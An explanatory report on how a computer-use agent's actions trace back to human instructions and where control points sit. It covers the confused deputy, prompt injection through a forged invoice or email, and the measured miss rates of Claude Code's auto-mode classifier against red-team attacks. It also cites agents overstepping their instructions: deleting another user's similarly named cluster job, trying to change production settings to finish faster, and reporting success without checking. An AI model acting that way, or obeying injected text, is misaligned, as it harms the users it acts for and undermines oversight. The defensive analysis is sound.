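# Tracing an AI agent's actions to human instructions, and where to place control in computer use

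## How an instruction becomes an action on a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on a person's behalf, either by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes or by calling programs directly. The person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps. The instruction takes effect through a model, the software that runs the model, an operating system, a browser and a server. Different companies usually own these components, and no component receives everything the person had in mind.

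Attributing an AI agent's action means establishing which software acted, whose authority it used, and whether a person's instruction called for the action. A control point is any place between instruction and effect where someone can allow, change, stop or record the action. The same point does not always provide both good control and good attribution. For example, a bank can refuse a payment, but it never receives the instruction its customer typed to the agent.

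For example, a user might type "pay this month's invoice from the plumber" to an agent that works in her browser, where she is already logged in to her email and bank.

### From the typed sentence to the bank

Her seven-word sentence says that she wants a payment made, and roughly to whom and for what. It doesn't specify which account the money should come from, on what day, or what should happen if the plumber sent two invoices or asked for twice the usual sum. She may have firm views on all of that, but since she didn't type them, the only way to recover them later is to ask her.

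The model receives her seven words along with other instructions. The operator, who configures and runs the agent, writes standing instructions (the system prompt) and picks the tools that the model may use. When an operator switches on computer use for the Claude models, Anthropic's interface adds another prompt, according to the company's *Computer use tool*. That prompt and the tool definitions come to about 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the user normally sees none of them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats Anthropic, operators and users as separate principals, or parties on whose authority the model acts. OpenAI ranks instructions from itself, developers and users by authority, and expects its models, when they work as agents, to fill in details that an instruction leaves out. The user's sentence is still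 intact at this stage, but a payment could now also follow from an operator instruction that she has never read, such as a rule to pay every invoice on the day it arrives.

The model then requests a screenshot. The harness, the software that carries out the model's proposed actions and returns the results, captures the screen and sends back an image. The image shows whatever is visible, such as the inbox, the invoice, an advertisement, and a half-open chat window. Text written by the plumber and by strangers now enters the model's input together with the user's request. This text cannot all be excluded, because the model needs the amount and the account number, which are on the invoice but not in the instruction.

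The model then outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. In Anthropic's format, a click consists of the action's name, `left_click`, and two numbers that give a position in pixels on the screenshot. Google calls the equivalent output of its model a "suggested" call, which is accurate because nothing has happened yet. The call has no field for the reason behind the click. The model may write a line of explanation beside it, but that line is also model output and is no better evidence of what the user meant than the click is.

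Claude can return a batch of actions (click, type, take a screenshot) in a single turn, and one batch can finish a multistep job by itself. Anthropic therefore advises operators who want a human to confirm consequential actions to run that check before each action in the batch. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate interfaces by writing code. A single script can contain loops and conditions, so one proposal might cover the whole payment form.

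The harness executes the action that the model proposes. OpenAI warns developers that the status "completed" on a call means only that the model has finished generating it, and that their application still has to execute it. The harness is usually the last place on the path that holds both the user's sentence and the proposed action, so it is the easiest place to compare them. It also holds the evidence, because screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes stay in the operator's environment and not with Anthropic. Anyone who later wants to compare the payment with the request depends on the operator having kept those files and being willing to hand them over.

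From the harness the operating system receives an input event. Microsoft describes the developer's code at this step as simulating the actions of a human at a computer. The event carries a pointer position and a button press. The sentence is gone, and so are the system prompt and the screenshot that made the click a sensible one. (Some harnesses drive the browser directly and skip this step, with the same loss.)

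The browser finds the element under the pointer at that instant and runs the code that the web page attached to it. If the page has shifted since the screenshot, the click lands on something else, so OpenAI's sample code rechecks the position of its one permitted button immediately before clicking. When the element is the bank's "confirm" button, the browser sends a request to the bank and attaches the session cookie, the token that the bank issued when the user logged in. The action gains the user's authority at this step, because the login is held in the browser and was not in the conversation with the model. The browser has no record of what the user asked the model to do.

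The bank's server receives a valid order from a logged-in customer, with a payee and a sum. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a threat analysis from Microsoft, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) found that receiving services have no reliable way to tell whether a user or the agent started an action. Their finding concerns services in general, not banks specifically. If a bank requires a fresh code from the customer's phone, it gets some evidence that she was present, but none about the instruction she typed.

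After each action, the harness returns a new screenshot and the model proposes the next action, until the model answers in plain text instead of a tool call. That answer, such as "I've paid the plumber", is also model output, and a user who reads only that message has weaker evidence of what happened than anyone else on the path from instruction to action. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the result, and OpenAI tells developers to verify the outcome in the application itself.

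### Three questions about one payment

Suppose a user disputes a payment from her account. Someone then has to establish which software acted, whose authority it used, and whether her instruction called for the payment. For an ordinary payment, answering one of these questions answers the others, but when an agent is involved, there are several ways the other questions can remain open.

If the agent paid last month's invoice by mistake, the agent acted and used the user's authority, but her instruction did not call for the payment. If she pressed the button herself while the agent sat idle in another window, she was the one who acted, though the bank's entry might look identical. If she works for a small firm and the operator has given the agent the firm's bank login, her instruction called for the payment, but the authority was the firm's. The login does not show whether she was entitled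 to spend the firm's money.

In the worst version, the invoice contains a forged line giving a new account number. The software and the authority are the same as with a genuine invoice. The third question no longer has a clear answer, because she asked for a payment on that invoice and the agent made one, but the money went to a thief.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey that sorts the parties into layers of principals, traces the difficulty to a separation of roles. The person who asks, the program that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The survey also stresses an old distinction, made urgent by agents, between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which determines whether that party may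 take a particular action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for the action.

Engineers can build systems that record the answers to the first two questions. The third, whether an action fits the meaning of the instruction, is harder to answer because the instruction was vague. Even with a complete log of every click in the plumber's payment, two reasonable people could disagree about whether "this month's invoice" included the one that arrived on the 31st.

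### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programs misused permissions people had given them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the software architect Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX called STAT, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory.

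The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then wrote over the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers have good reasons to use those. Checking for the name SYSX would not work, because the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code and some customers might have legitimate access there. Checking for BILL would protect that file but leave every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler was a deputy with two sets of authority, the customer's and its own. It had no way to specify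 which to use for a given file, so it mixed them up.

Tymshare tried a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy became convinced that the solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for his output file instead of a file name. He has no capability for BILL, so he cannot make the compiler write to it, and no programmer has to add a check to prevent this.

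The forged invoice works the same way. An account number is a name, like BILL, and anyone can write one down. The power to send money to that account comes from the user's bank session, and the agent supplies it. A capability that permitted one payment to the plumber's known account, up to some limit, would defeat the forger, but it would not prevent the agent from paying the wrong month's invoice. Somebody would also have to write the capability from those seven words, when the amount is in a document the agent has not read yet.

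### Ambient authority and injected instructions

The problem with the compiler was ambient authority, which is permission a program has because of the account it runs under, regardless of the request it is handling. The program names an object and an operation, and the system checks whether that program may perform the operation on that object. Windows and Unix mostly work this way, with each program running on the authority of the user who started it. A website login works similarly. The browser attaches a cookie to the requests it sends to the bank, and the cookie identifies the customer's session but contains nothing about the task.

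An agent in the user's logged-in session therefore inherits all of her authority there, even if no one decided that it should. She wanted only one invoice paid, but the session may also let the agent read years of statements, change her postal address, or transfer her entire balance to a stranger. Jones and colleagues treat this as the typical deployment, with authenticated cookies, no new login between tasks, and no fine-grained limits on what the user has delegated. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, protects the rest of her computer. But once she logs in to the bank from inside the sandbox, the agent can access her bank account.

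Ambient authority is more dangerous the more easily other people can steer the program that has it. The customer at Tymshare could steer the compiler only through a file name. An agent takes in free text from every page it reads, and prompt injection is any of that text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, the plumber's email might include an instruction for "the assistant" to forward the last ten bank statements. Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to act on untrusted content.

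Developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Anthropic states that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist such commands and runs classifiers on screenshots to flag suspicious text and steer the model to check where an instruction came from. It still advises operators to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions. OpenAI's rule is that text on a page cannot grant permission. The rule is correct, but developers still have to build the controls that enforce it. OpenAI asks them to apply those controls in their own application and execution environment as well as in the model's instructions.

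### Fixed effects and chosen steps

When a customer checks the payee and sum in a banking app and presses the payment button, the app sends that order, as its programmers designed it to. Her press is decent evidence of what she wanted because the button's effect was fixed before she pressed it. In conventional applications, as Surapani and colleagues put it, designers can tie authorization to a user, an object or a transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and arguments that the model made up may all come between the request and the action. The same request can produce different sequences of clicks on different days.

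Ordinary software can also do damage, as Hardy's compiler did when it destroyed the billing records. Finding that fault in advance would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, which is tedious but finite work. Nobody can list every situation in advance for an agent that composes its own steps on any website it visits.

Developers partly control how much an agent chooses. OpenAI offers a separate service, Decisions, for applications that already have a full list of allowed actions, with complete arguments, so that the model only picks from the list. Its samples for the freer kind of agent can also set tight limits. In one, the software permits only screenshots and a left click on a single control. In another, the agent may type only the name "Mira" into a form. An agent this restricted is about as easy to account for as a button, but it couldn't do the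 kind of task that agents are used for, such as paying a plumber whose invoice it had never seen.

### The control points on the path

In the order in which the instruction meets them, these are the places where someone can intervene or keep a record:

- The user can put the payee, the sum and the date into the instruction, or the agent can ask her for them.
- The operator decides which tools, accounts and websites the agent can reach at all.
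- The model's developer can train it to rank instructions by source and to ignore commands in outside text.
- Software around the model can fix a plan before the model reads any outside material.
- At the tool call, the harness can test each proposed action against a rule, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.
- The execution environment can confine the agent to certain files and network addresses.
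- The operating system can offer a trusted path, a channel between a person and the security part of the system that no other program can imitate or alter.
- The browser can run the agent in a fresh profile, without the user's existing logins.
- The receiving service can ask for new proof of identity, cap the sum, or demand a signed statement of what the user permitted.
- After the fact, investigators can work from whatever records the operator and the receiving service kept.

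## Clicks and key presses as proof of human intent

Security engineers relied on keyboard and mouse input as evidence of human intent long before anyone built AI agents. A program's account of what its user wants can be false. But for most of the history of personal computing, if the operating system could tell that a key press came from the hardware, that was good evidence that a person was present, and perhaps some evidence of what they wanted.

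### The secure attention key

One old way to steal a password was to leave a shared computer running a program that displayed an exact copy of the login screen, so that the next user would type her password into it. The defence is a trusted path, a protected channel between a person and the security part of the system. The term comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, which required such a path for logging in and allowed only the user to start it.

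On Windows she starts it by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Del, the system's secure attention key. Every key press reaches the kernel first, because the kernel is the core of the operating system and controls the hardware. It passes ordinary keys on to whichever program is in front, but it keeps this combination and brings up the genuine security screen. A fake login program never receives the keys, so it cannot respond with another fake. (There is one exception: an administrator can permit remote-support software to trigger the sequence without a keyboard.)

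The key protects the person from a fake login screen. It gives the system evidence only that someone pressed three keys, and no information about what that person means to do after logging in.

### A button that grants exactly what it shows

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) sought to infer permission from a click. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions at installation, and a user who accepted it gave the app permanent access to everything on the list. iOS prompted the user the first time an app requested access to something. People paid little attention to the lists and learned to dismiss the prompts. Yet when they pressed the camera button in a photo app, they were already showing that they wanted the app to use the camera. The operating system could not use that press as permission because the app drew the button, and the system had no way to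 determine what pressing it meant.

In the new design, the app only reserves a spot on its screen for a camera button. A privileged program called a resource monitor, which alone controls the camera, draws the button. When the user presses it, the kernel notifies the monitor, which takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never gets access to the camera, so it cannot take its picture later, when the phone points at something else. For longer uses, such as navigation, a press opens a session that lasts until the user ends it or closes the app.

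A press shows the user's intent only if the user saw the real button. The kernel therefore prevents the app from changing the button's pixels, and it activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds. This prevents an app from capturing a press by sliding a button under a finger already on its way down. The press must also come from the user, so the kernel delivers input from physical devices only to the program the user is working in and lets no application generate input for another.

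Roesner and colleagues built the design into a research operating system. Of the published security bugs that concerned access to the user's devices and data, they judged that the design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. They also examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of a sensitive resource. Of these, 62 percent needed access only at the moment of a user's action or for a session that the action began, and only five apps needed full permanent access. In a survey of 186 people, most believed that an app could not use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button, as would be the case under this design. Larger majorities said that an app shouldn't be able to.

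A user can press a button without intending what it does. Roesner and colleagues describe a game of tic-tac-toe in which the circles are buttons that grant access to the player's location. The player sees the buttons and presses them herself, but she thinks she is only playing a game. Roesner and colleagues leave such tricks to the law, reasoning that a developer who builds one has plainly shown criminal intent.

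### A signature for a recent key press

The camera button works inside one computer. Mail servers and banks cannot see the user's screen, and they cannot rely on anything her operating system reports if malicious software has taken over her machine. *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009) addresses this case, focusing on botnets, which are networks of hijacked home computers that send spam, flood websites with requests and earn money by clicking on advertisements.

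Their system puts a small program, the attester, underneath the operating system, where it can watch the keyboard and mouse directly. A security chip in the computer checks the attester's code at startup and releases the signing key only if the code is unaltered. When the user sends an email, the process runs as follows:

1. The mail program computes a hash of the whole message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, and passes it to the attester with a request for a signature.
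2. The attester checks how long ago someone last pressed a key or a mouse button. For web requests the limit is one second. For email the attester can instead report the delays and leave the receiver to set the limit.
3. If the press was recent enough, the attester signs the hash together with a number that prevents reuse.
4. The receiving server checks the signature, compares the hash with the message it received, and gives signed messages better treatment.

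The attester estimates intent from timing alone. Gummadi and colleagues considered two better methods. The attester could have taken over the screen and displayed a prompt for the user to confirm that she meant to send the message, but people tire of such prompts and click OK on all of them. It could also have compared the message with the keys she had recently pressed and raised an alarm if, say, less than 60 percent of the text matched. They dropped the comparison because real users switch windows, paste and overwrite so much that the matching became too complicated.

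Under the simpler rule, malicious software can wait until the user types something and then get its own message signed. A companion rule limits the damage by allowing at most one signature per second. *AWare*, a later paper on programs that misuse microphones and other sensors, identifies the same weakness in designs that authorise whichever operation follows a user's input. In such designs, a malicious app can make its request first and use a click meant for another app.

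To measure what the limit achieves, Gummadi and colleagues combined a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at Intel with recorded botnet traffic. They assumed the worst case, a botnet that waits for human activity. The amount of spam passing a well-tuned filter fell by more than 92 percent, and the filter no longer discarded any legitimate mail. Servers could also have given lower priority to 89 percent of the flooding requests and refused 87 percent of the fraudulent clicks without turning away a human request. These simulations on recorded traffic show that the method reduces the overall volume of abuse. About one fraudulent click in eight still came with a valid signature, a rate too high for a bank, though an advertising company could tolerate it.

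### Clicks that no hand made

Both designs treat software that presses buttons as the attacker. Seven of the browser bugs that Roesner and colleagues count as solved involved programs issuing clicks or drags that the user never made. A computer-use agent's harness also issues clicks and drags that the user never made, but it does so at the user's request.

Suppose the user from the first section runs her agent on a system with the 2012 buttons. If the kernel's rule stays in place, the agent cannot press any of them, and she must return to the computer whenever a task needs one. If someone relaxes the rule so that the agent's clicks enter the same event stream as hers, the agent can press the buttons and grant access. A stranger's email may have steered it to do so, but the system would record the access as her decision.

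With Not-a-Bot, the outcome depends on what else she is doing. The agent's clicks don't come from the physical mouse, so the attester does not sign while she is out of the room. If she is writing to her sister in another window while the agent pays the plumber, she has typed within the last second, so the attester signs the payment. The signature is valid and the hash matches. Checking the payment's content against her keystrokes would catch this, because she never typed the plumber's account number, but it would also reject every legitimate payment by an agent, since people delegate a task to avoid typing the details.

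Gummadi and colleagues foresaw software that sends email on a user's behalf. For a script that runs unattended, the user presses a reserved key combination and enters how many messages she approves in advance. The attester stores these approvals in memory and ties each one to a message once the script has written it. The user approves messages before their content exists, and other software could pose as the script and use up the approvals. This early design fairly closely resembles delegation to an AI agent, including these two problems.

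Operating systems mark some software-generated input. When a Windows program uses the standard function for simulating a click, the event carries a flag marking it as injected, which other programs on the machine can read. Similarly, a web page can check whether an event came from the browser or from a script on the page. But if a harness controls the browser through its debugging interface, this check identifies its clicks as coming from the browser.

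The Windows flag, when present, is good evidence that software produced the click, but it doesn't identify the program or the person behind it. On-screen keyboards and remote-support tools also inject input, often with a human choosing every key. The absence of the flag is weaker evidence that a person clicked. A cheap USB device can present itself to the computer as a keyboard and type whatever its owner has programmed, and Gummadi and colleagues assumed that users would not build custom input hardware. An agent running outside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) can also send clicks through the simulated mouse, and these look like hardware input to the operating system inside. The flag stays on the user's machine, so a bank that wants evidence of a person has to ask for it separately, for example with a passkey that signs only after a fingerprint or PIN.

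### Telling people and agents apart by how they work

Without a reliable mark, a company could try to recognise agents by their behaviour. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on whether that can work. It analyses records of 30 computer tasks, each done by eight sighted people, eight blind people who use screen readers, and an agent in two setups (ordinary screen access and a screen reader).

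They described every record at four levels. The lowest lists the operations, such as a click, a scroll or a key press. The second describes what each operation did in the interface, such as selecting a button, which closed a dialog box. The third groups these into methods, such as opening a file or editing a paragraph, and the fourth names the goal. Rules assigned the labels at the lowest level, and a language model assigned most of the others. The model's labels matched those of human annotators for 77 to 87 percent of actions, depending on the label.

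One measure counts how often single actions and runs of two or three occur in each record, then compares the counts on a scale where 100 means the same mix of actions. The baseline is the similarity among people.

| Level | Sighted people with each other | Ordinary agent with sighted people | Blind people with each other | Screen-reader agent with blind people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 86.2 | 42.8 | 93.8 | 88.7 |
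| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 | 71.4 | 70.7 |

At the level of clicks and keys, the ordinary agent resembled sighted people half as much as they resembled each other. It double-clicked about twice as often as they did and never dragged anything. When it stopped typing, it went straight to selecting something 86 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people, who otherwise mostly moved around the interface first. At the level of methods, the difference almost disappeared. Opening things made up 37 percent of the agent's methods and 38 percent of the sighted group's. The agents still seldom looked for help or closed spare windows, though part of that gap may come from comparing one agent with eight people, who together produce more variety.

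The screen-reader agent is a difficult case for detecting agents from their operations. It scored close to the blind participants even at the lowest level, because both used only the keyboard and the labels do not distinguish one key from another. The actual keys did differ, with the agent using 102 distinct keys and shortcuts and the blind group using 225.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify which of the 16 people and two agent setups had produced a record. Using the second level, what each operation did, it identified the agents' records correctly 83 percent of the time. Using methods alone, it was correct 20 percent of the time, where guessing would give under 6 percent. They ran this test to study privacy, so it is weak evidence about an agent whose developer wants it to pass for a person. A developer could add drags and pauses, and the two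 setups already show how much an agent's behaviour changes with its tools.

Telling agents from people requires a fine-grained record of clicks and key presses, and the operating system and the browser are in the best position to keep it. A website can collect some of it through scripts on its pages. An investigator who has only a list of completed steps (opened the invoice, entered the payee, confirmed) has much less evidence and must rely on other signs, such as the timing of posts on a social network. A detector could also mistake people for machines. Blind and sighted participants differed sharply in their operations, so a detector trained on sighted people using a mouse could easily flag a blind customer.

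### A separate account for the agent

Microsoft has tried a more direct approach in Windows, which is to stop the agent from acting as the user. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025), it announced that agents acting for a user would get their own standard account on her computer and a contained environment to work in.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes this agent workspace as a separate Windows session with its own desktop. The agent can click through one program there while the user works in another, and it has only a limited view of what she is doing. Each agent has its own permissions. It can ask for access to six of her folders, including Documents and Downloads, and in later preview versions she can always allow this, refuse it, or have Windows ask every time. It can also use any program installed for all users of the machine and any folder open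 to all of them. Because the agent runs in a separate session, a user who tries to shut down while it is active may get a warning that someone else is using the PC.

Accounts have long been used to attribute actions, and they work well for agents. An agent with its own account changes files under its own name, so an administrator doesn't have to infer from double-clicks who made a change. Microsoft's stated goal is that all of an agent's actions should be observable and distinguishable from the user's, and it says Windows should be able to verify them with a tamper-evident log. Giving the agent a separate desktop also makes the user's clicks better evidence of her intent. If the agent's input goes to its own session, a click in the user's session is likely to be hers, and a click on a confirmation button there is stronger evidence that she approved the action than it would be on a shared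 desktop.

When Microsoft updated its support page in December 2025, the workspace was still experimental and off by default, and an administrator had to turn it on. Microsoft has more recently focused on Execution Containers, which enforce a written policy on the files and network addresses an agent may use. They appeared as an early preview in June 2026, when Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) promised that agents could do useful work without the full authority of the user's session. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels of isolation under the same policy, from single processes and sessions to small virtual machines, which were still planned. In October 2026 Microsoft made the containers generally available on Windows 11. The same announcement said that support for telling agent activity from user activity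 through Entra, the company's identity service, would come "soon", so customers still had to wait for part of the system that would attribute an agent's actions across an organisation.

Some agents will share the user's desktop. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, where Windows tags the processes the agent starts and their access tokens. This works well when the agent's own process opens a file. It seems to work less well when the agent clicks on a bank's website in a browser the user started, because the browser then contacts the bank under the user's login.

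Giving the agent a separate Windows account doesn't solve the problem at the bank either. Windows identifies the agent by its own name, but if the user logs in to her bank inside the agent's workspace, the bank receives her session cookie as before. The bank can't tell which software acted, because that information is in the logs on her computer, which it can't read.

The account also doesn't show whether she wanted the action. Microsoft's example for the containers is an agent that must update a website and may read the production server's settings but not change them. If the agent tries to change them to finish faster, the container blocks the change. But it would allow a bad edit to the website's own files, since the agent has to be able to write there. The forged invoice gets through in the same way. It is in the Documents folder, which the user has agreed to share, and Microsoft warns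 that malicious text in a document can override an agent's instructions. If the agent pays the thief, the log will correctly show that the agent opened the file and that she had given it access to the folder. To find out whether she wanted that payment, Windows would have to ask her before the money leaves.

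## Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits the files of a software project and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including delete the project. Until August 2026, it asked users for approval by default before most consequential actions. Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with an automatic check. Its published figures on both the prompts and the check provide unusually detailed evidence of how useful approvals are. However, Anthropic produced or commissioned nearly all of these figures, and it sells the product they describe.

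### What a prompt shows and what a yes permits

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads the project's files freely but asks for approval before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a common shell) and shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, `npm test`. The developer can approve the command, approve it and stop further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If she adds a comment to a refusal, Claude receives it as the reason.

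A plain yes approves one action. The second option creates a standing rule, which Claude Code saves in a settings file and applies to every later session in that project. A developer who chooses it on Monday has authorised commands that will run on Friday without her seeing them first. Anyone who later investigates one of those commands will find her rule, but no decision about that specific command.

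Developers can also write their own rules to allow an action, deny it, or require Claude Code to ask first. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. The harness enforces these rules. A typed instruction such as "never push to the main branch" can influence what the model attempts, but it does not change what the harness permits.

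The rules for shell commands match text, and Anthropic warns that denying a command does not create a security boundary around the program it starts. A person reading a command can also miss some of its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, gives cases in which a command matched the user's request but also had harmful effects that its text did not reveal.

### How closely people read

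Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93 percent of approval prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic did not publish the number of prompts or the period behind either figure. It sees the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

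The approval rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue. Most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9 percent of them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic, through a research vendor, hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

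The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder, and these testers still missed most of the dangerous commands. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start.

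Many developers had already turned off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions covered interpreters such as Python, and permission to run any Python program is close to permission to run anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all the prompts.

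### Supervision by interruption

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), published before auto mode existed, used records of real sessions to study how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work that each follow one user message), compared with 5 percent for new users. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

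Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of the study, reports that experienced users have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. That is plausible, but the records also fit other explanations. Users who approve every action can refuse at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. People who distrust the agent may also stop using it before they count as experienced. The default settings required approval for each action, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that part of the change may therefore come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

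Interrupting an agent works well when someone can undo its actions. A developer who sees Claude rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent is paying the plumber from the first section, the money may be gone by the time the user sees the confirmation page.

### A classifier in the person's place

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) covered the launch of auto mode in March, when it was available only on Team plans and an administrator had to approve its use. From August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in it. In auto mode a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. As Anthropic described the process in March, it works as follows:

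1. Claude Code lets some actions through without the classifier. These include reading files, anything covered by a narrow permission the user has written, and edits inside the project, which she can review and reverse. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for all Python programs.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which gives a one-word verdict under instructions to err towards blocking.
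3. If the verdict is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning through it, and makes the final decision.
4. Claude receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code turns to the person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that Claude cannot argue for its actions. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, because they may contain hostile instructions. A separate program screens those contents and warns Claude about suspicious passages.

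The classifier has to judge whether the user's instruction called for the action. Under its own instructions, whatever Claude chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the job might have belonged to somebody else.

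Anthropic tested the classifier on three collections of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions among 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

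The quick first verdict missed only 6.6 percent of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. Anthropic added the second look to reduce these false alarms and accepted more misses as a result.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code), which does not clearly permit overwriting the project's history. The phrase "this month's invoice" was ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

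Withholding outside material also leaves the classifier unable to check some details. If Claude tries to cancel a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked it up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection. A classifier built this way would have the same difficulty with the plumber's payment, because the account number is on the invoice, which the classifier does not read.

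### Later tests of auto mode

In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic gave the classifier the same dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding an approval prompt to the classifier would have made almost no difference for people who read as attentively as these testers did.

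Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions.

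Outside firms ran two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09 percent of the attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, so the second test is limited evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

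### Illustration: what each catch costs

The value of a prompt depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. As a made-up example, suppose a firm has 100 developers, each developer reviews 100 proposed actions a day, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. The firm then reviews 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful.

The table applies several catch rates to those 10 harmful actions. It also assumes that the classifier wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless actions, or about 40 a day.

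| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful actions that pass each day | Interruptions or blocks per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, average in the paid experiment | 13.6% | 8.6 | 7,350 prompts |
| Person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5 | 20,000 prompts |
| Very careful person (assumed) | 90% | 1.0 | 1,110 prompts |
| Classifier, on the 52 real cases | 83% | 1.7 | 5.8 blocks |
| Classifier, in the paid experiment | 89% | 1.1 | 5.5 blocks |

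The very careful reviewers stop the most harm, but together they would spend nearly 28 hours a day reading prompts, at ten seconds each. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually only has to try again. The comparison is rough because the miss rates and the false alarm rate come from different sets of actions.

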